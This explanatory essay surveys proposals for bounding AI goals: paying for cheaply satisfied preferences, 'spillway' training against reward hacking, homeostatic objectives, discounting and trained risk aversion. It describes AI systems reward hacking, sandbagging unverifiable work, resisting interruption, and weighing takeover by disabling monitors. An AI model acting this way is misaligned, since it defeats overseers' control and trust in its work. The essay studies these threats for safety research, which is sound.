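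## Can developers keep an AI system's goals bounded, and at what cost?

Giving an AI system a finite task doesn't guarantee that its goal is limited, so a developer who wants a limit may have to build it into the goal. Quantilizers and aspiration-based designs restrict how an agent chooses its actions. Other proposals change the goal itself, by satisfying wishes that are easy to satisfy, balancing several limited objectives, or giving later results less weight.

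### Paying for cheap wishes

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) considers the possibility that training gives an AI preferences nobody intended, such as for high scores from whatever grades its work. Some of these preferences would take very little to satisfy. For example, a developer can award a perfect score without changing the model that customers use. It proposes satisfying such preferences as long as nobody catches the AI behaving dangerously. It compares them to hunger. Good people get hungry, but almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat.

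The payment has to leave the AI with little to gain by taking more. To find the right amount, the developer offers the AI a choice during a real task between a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, and a gamble. The gamble gives a 99% chance of whatever inexpensive thing the AI wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as no payment. The developer adjusts S until the AI is indifferent between the two. If the thing it wants most is worth 1 to it and the neutral outcome is worth 0, then S is worth 0.99. The developer repeats this for other kinds of task, because the AI may want different things in a chat and in a coding job. The developer also honours every offer, so that the AI has reason to believe the next one.

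The certain reward stands for cooperation and the gamble for subversion. Suppose an AI usually scores 0.4 through honest work, and could get 1 by disabling its monitors or 0 if caught. Without the reward, it has reason to try if its chance of success is above 40%. With a reward worth 0.99, it needs a chance above 99%. If it is only 90% sure that the developer will provide the reward, the threshold falls to 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. The reward would also make it harder for an outsider to win the AI over by offering the same thing.

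However, the test compares S only with things the developer can easily offer. An AI that wants the highest possible score, with no maximum, might be indifferent at S and still expect far more from seizing the computer that keeps the score. So the method works only for a wish that already has a satiation point. Redwood Research excludes several kinds of wish for related reasons, including a wish to influence the models that do a company's most important work and a wish for reward as a means to long-term power. On its alignment blog, OpenAI similarly distinguishes a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding modification. Giving approval to the second kind of model leaves its real objective unsatisfied.

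An AI may also have both kinds of goal. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 0.9 for the perfect score and 0.1 for an ambitious goal that the AI can't achieve any other way. Cooperation with the payment is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, so the AI still needs about an 89% chance of success to prefer a takeover. But if the ambitious goal is open-ended and achieving it adds 100 instead of 0.1, a chance of less than 1% is enough.

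Satiation can even make such an AI more dangerous in work that nobody can check. Once its score is safe, the ambitious goal may be the only unintended motive still influencing its work, and the AI might do the work badly on purpose. Redwood Research therefore wants developers to be fairly confident that nearly all of an AI's unintended wishes are easy to satisfy before they rely on satiation, which is harder than finding the wishes that are easy to satisfy. The method also fails if the AI is almost sure that a takeover would succeed, even if it is wrong. An AI may treat the artificial lottery in the test differently from its own chance of failing at something difficult, so an overconfident AI could pass the test and still attempt a takeover.

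The proposal includes a small trial on Claude Opus 4.6. The model could choose a $50 donation to charity, with $5 extra for doing a history question well, or a 90% chance of something it wanted more. It chose the donation in one of two attempts and declined to choose in the other. Both times it denied having hidden preferences of this kind. The trial therefore produced no indifference point from which to set a payment. The model might have no such wishes, or it might have concluded from the researchers' explanation that admitting to them would look bad.

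### A first test of satiation

Payment also can't stop a model that reward hacks out of habit, because the model may have no desire that payment could satisfy. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests deliberately teaching the model a desire that can be fully satisfied, before reinforcement learning teaches it something worse. The model would want a score of 1 on its current task and would not want a higher one. During training it has to earn that score. Afterwards developers guarantee the score, hoping that helpful motives will then decide what the model does. The proposal is named after the channel that releases excess water from a dam.

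*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* describes a direct test on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with this wish for a score. They then gave it 200 examples in which PRISM-4, whose score is not guaranteed, decides to cheat on a programming problem. Next, they used reinforcement learning to train it on 93 problems, each with a wrong test, so that correct programs failed and the model had to cheat to get full marks. Finally, they gave the model ten new problems and told it that its score was guaranteed.

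| Method | Cheating on the new problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway training, with the 200 examples | about 10% |
| Spillway training, without the examples | about 100% |
| Asking the model to cheat during training, in general terms | about 50% |
| Asking it to cheat in one specific way during training | about 0% |

The last two rows use inoculation prompting, a rival method that gives the model permission to cheat in training so that it won't learn to cheat without permission. The comparison gives spillway training an advantage, because inoculation prompting had no preparatory training. The specific request did best, but a developer who can describe the trick in advance can probably detect and penalise it anyway.

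The 10% figure looks like satiation, but commenters suggested a simpler explanation, that the model may have learned to cheat when its instructions contain one phrase and not when they contain another. Training with two unrelated phrases would test this. When its score wasn't guaranteed, the model also cheated on easy problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned full marks, so it hadn't quite learned the intended goal. The experiment didn't measure whether a guaranteed score makes a model less useful. All the training problems were flawed, so training on them couldn't teach a useful skill.

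### Several limits at once

Roland Pihlakas, a BioBlue researcher, proposes giving an AI many limited objectives. The idea is based on homeostasis, in which an animal attends to whichever need is furthest from its target. Pihlakas argues that an AI built this way would have less reason to push any one objective to an extreme.

A two-variable example shows the effect. Suppose a factory has 20 hours of machine time and can make two boxes of clips or one box of pins per hour. The owner needs ten boxes of each. Let *x* be the number of boxes of clips and *y* the number of boxes of pins.

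| Score | Best use of the time | Clips | Pins |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 20 hours on clips | 40 | 0 |
| √x + √y | 13.3 hours on clips, 6.7 on pins | 26.7 | 6.7 |
| −(x − 10)² − (y − 10)² | 5 hours on clips, 10 on pins, 5 idle | 10 | 10 |

With the plain sum, the factory makes only clips because they take less time. The square roots are concave, so each extra box of one kind adds less than the one before, and the factory makes some of both. But it still uses every hour, and would use more if it could. Only the third score makes it stop, because an eleventh box of either kind lowers the score.

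Squaring also affects how the factory handles a shortage of time. With only 10 hours, it makes 8 boxes of clips and 6 of pins, because one large shortfall lowers the score more than two smaller ones. If the score were the sum of the two counts, each capped at 10, the factory would fill the clip order and make 5 boxes of pins.

Like the content recommender in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the factory still has no reason to protect anything its score leaves out. If running the machines pollutes a river, the factory pollutes it for 15 hours. The developer can add pollution as a third term with a target of zero, and squaring would then make a large spill count far more heavily than a small one, but the developer has to anticipate the pollution to include it.

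A balanced agent may also keep recounting its stock. Pihlakas replies that other needs soon become more worthwhile than another count, but that works only while effort is scarce. A critic noted that the agent could leave a copy of itself to guard the stock. Pihlakas answers that the agent would have to take into account how the copy affects its other objectives, but this would restrain the copy only where its work disturbs one of those objectives.

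Pihlakas also expects such agents to be easier to interrupt. They have less to lose from an interruption than a maximiser with an open-ended goal, but they still have some reason to stay on, because their levels drift while they are off. The developer would therefore have to make accepting interruptions one of the agent's objectives.

According to Pihlakas, staff-planning software has used this kind of scoring successfully for about fifteen years. A programmer writes the formula that the software calculates with, but a language model has to learn the targets from training or read them in its instructions. In BioBlue, the models sometimes drove one level far above its target even when the instructions gave that target.

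### Deadlines and discounting

A developer could also make an AI care less about the future, so that plans which take decades are hardly worth making. One reader of the satiation proposal suggested training an AI to want a tungsten cube to stay on a particular desk. A moment *t* years from now would count for e^(−0.231t), so the value falls by about 21% a year. The share of the total value that comes from the first *T* years is

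1 − e^(−0.231T).

Keeping the cube in place for three years provides half of the total value, ten years provides 90% and thirty years provides 99.9%. The reader chose this rate so that half the value would fall within the three years that a company might use the model. A cube takes almost nothing to provide, and keeping it in place doesn't interfere with training, whereas a promise about rewards might. But the reader thought that AIs would want reward anyway, so it might be easier to strengthen that desire than to add a new one.

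Would this AI still try to take control? Suppose it expects a 5% chance each year that someone will remove the cube for good. If it cooperates, it can expect a share of

0.231/(0.231 + 0.05) = 82%

of the greatest possible value. If it could seize control at once and make the cube safe forever, it would accept up to an 18% risk of failing and losing the cube immediately. So it does have reason to seek control in the first three years, and the early years are when control is worth most to it. If the developers reduce the yearly chance of removal to 1%, the acceptable risk falls to about 4%.

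Discounting discourages slow plans more than fast ones. If the AI has to take the risk now but would gain control only after ten years, the largest risk it accepts falls from 18% to 1.3%. An agent that didn't discount would accept almost any risk in either case, since it would expect the cube to last about 20 years under human control and forever under its own.

An AI that wants only the cube accepts the same risks in year four as in year one, because it faces the same choice. Half the original value is left after three years, and half of that lies in the next three. With a fixed deadline, the risk it accepts would fall over time. If the cube counted fully for three years and not at all afterwards, the AI would accept a 7% risk at the start, 2.5% with a year left, and none once the deadline had passed. But it would also be indifferent to any damage its actions caused after that date, and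 a steep discount rate has much the same drawback.

Impatience also makes it harder to pay an AI later. Forethought suggests delaying payment for work that people can't yet evaluate, such as research on aligning more powerful systems. At a discount rate of 10% a year, an AI that would accept $394 today would need about $633 in five years, and at the cube's rate it would need about $1,250. An AI that barely values results twenty years away also has little reason of its own to care whether the research succeeds.

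### Training a ceiling into a model

All these designs assume that training can produce the intended limit. Experiments in 2026 tested this most directly for risk aversion. Forethought recommends training AIs to value their resources along the curve

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the curve levels off. With α = 0.01, $100 is worth 0.63 and $1,000 is worth 0.99995. An AI with this curve gains almost nothing from a universe of resources that it couldn't get from $1,000. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, but gives people a 51% chance of keeping their word, a payment of $394 is enough to make it cooperate.

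A curve that levels off too quickly causes a different problem, because it can make the AI steal a small amount now rather than wait for a chance at much more. Suppose the AI can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or wait for a 51% chance of $394. It waits at α = 0.01 but steals the $10 if α is above about 0.07.

Developers can't safely train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they would have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small model. The researchers trained it on imaginary gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered it prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safer "Cooperate" option about 2% of the time. This rose to around 70% after training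 on worked answers, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity directly.

The improvement is considerable, because the model had seen nothing close to the larger prizes. But a system that took the safe option 70% of the time, independently each time, would do so ten times in a row only about 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the caution isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. The gambles were also hypothetical, and a model that answers cautiously in a questionnaire may act differently when it has a real opportunity.

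A written description of the desired character may carry over better than examples of gambles. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the character in statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and specified the same curve. They gave the description to one copy of each model and trained another copy to respond in the same way without it. They tried this on two Qwen models and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters.

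All four models followed the description well when it was in their instructions, but the two Gemma models learned it much more fully from training than the other two did. When the researchers changed the format of the decisions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words like "likely", the best-trained Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked gambles. On Gemma, however, training on worked gambles did as well or better.

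In one test, the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that required it to tell a slightly good gamble from a slightly bad one. The training also unintentionally strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards. In this case the side effect might discourage long-range plans, but it shows that training one limit can change other preferences.

Newer models seem to be becoming less risk-averse when developers don't train them otherwise. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a certain number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on their scale. Many of the newest models calculated the expected amount, even when the payoffs or the setting changed. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious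 and more sensitive to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. Most of the tests used even odds, so they provide little evidence about how a model would treat a small chance of an enormous prize. But the results suggest that more capable models won't acquire Forethought's curve unless developers train them to have it.

### The cost in usefulness

A satisfied system might not work as hard. Redwood Research reports that this was the most disputed part of its proposal. Some reviewers couldn't see why the system would become less useful, and others thought it almost certainly would. The desire for reward may keep a model trying after its program has failed ten times. A developer could keep a small bonus for good work, or train the satisfied model until it performs as well as before. But that training might undo the satiation if the model learns to care so much about the bonus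 that the guaranteed reward no longer satisfies it.

The proposal might also improve work on some tasks. A model that aims for a high score has reason to make its safety research look good, even if that doesn't make the research better. If its score is guaranteed and its other motives are helpful, it can concentrate on the research. Nobody has tested this yet, and the benefit would matter most where people can't easily judge the result.

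Forethought argues that a ceiling on the value of money needn't reduce effort. A utility function describes choices between gambles, so an AI that gains less utility from the thousandth dollar than from the tenth won't necessarily work less for it. This is correct if effort doesn't lower the AI's utility. But suppose each job lowers it by 0.00001. With α = 0.01, a $10 fee adds 0.095 if the AI has no money, but only 0.000004 if it already has $1,000, so in the second case it turns the job down.

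A penalty on effort stops the paperclip maker from recounting forever, but it can also make a well-rewarded AI idle. Removing the penalty keeps the AI working but brings back the endless recounting. A developer could try to penalise only wasteful effort, but would then have to define which effort is wasteful.

Evidence is mixed on how much training for caution reduces a model's usefulness. Dhoot and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability, with the trained models' average scores on a broad knowledge test staying within 1.5 percentage points of the originals'. But training can also make a model less willing to take worthwhile risks, which a knowledge test doesn't measure. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score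 went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, and the caution also affected its economic forecasts. An investor looking for a good bet might lose money by following such a model's advice.

Many customers will want open-ended results, whatever the AI's own goals are. Forethought proposes paying a risk-averse AI in a way that makes it neutral about its customer's risks, as hedge funds do with their traders. Suppose profits can't exceed $1 million. If the customer pays the AI $69 for a profit of $500,000, $230 for $900,000 and $461 for $990,000, the rising fees cancel the curvature of the AI's utility function, which has α = 0.01. The AI's utility is then proportional to the profit, so it does best by maximising the customer's expected profit.

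The arrangement makes the AI useful to that customer but removes much of its restraint in doing the job. The AI's own wish for money is still nearly satisfied at $1,000, yet in business it behaves like an agent with the plain count, at least up to $1 million. It would have the same reason to fix prices or mislead suppliers as the models in Vending-Bench, unless it had other objections or expected to lose its fee. The customer could stop paying for profits above some target, but would have to be content with that amount.
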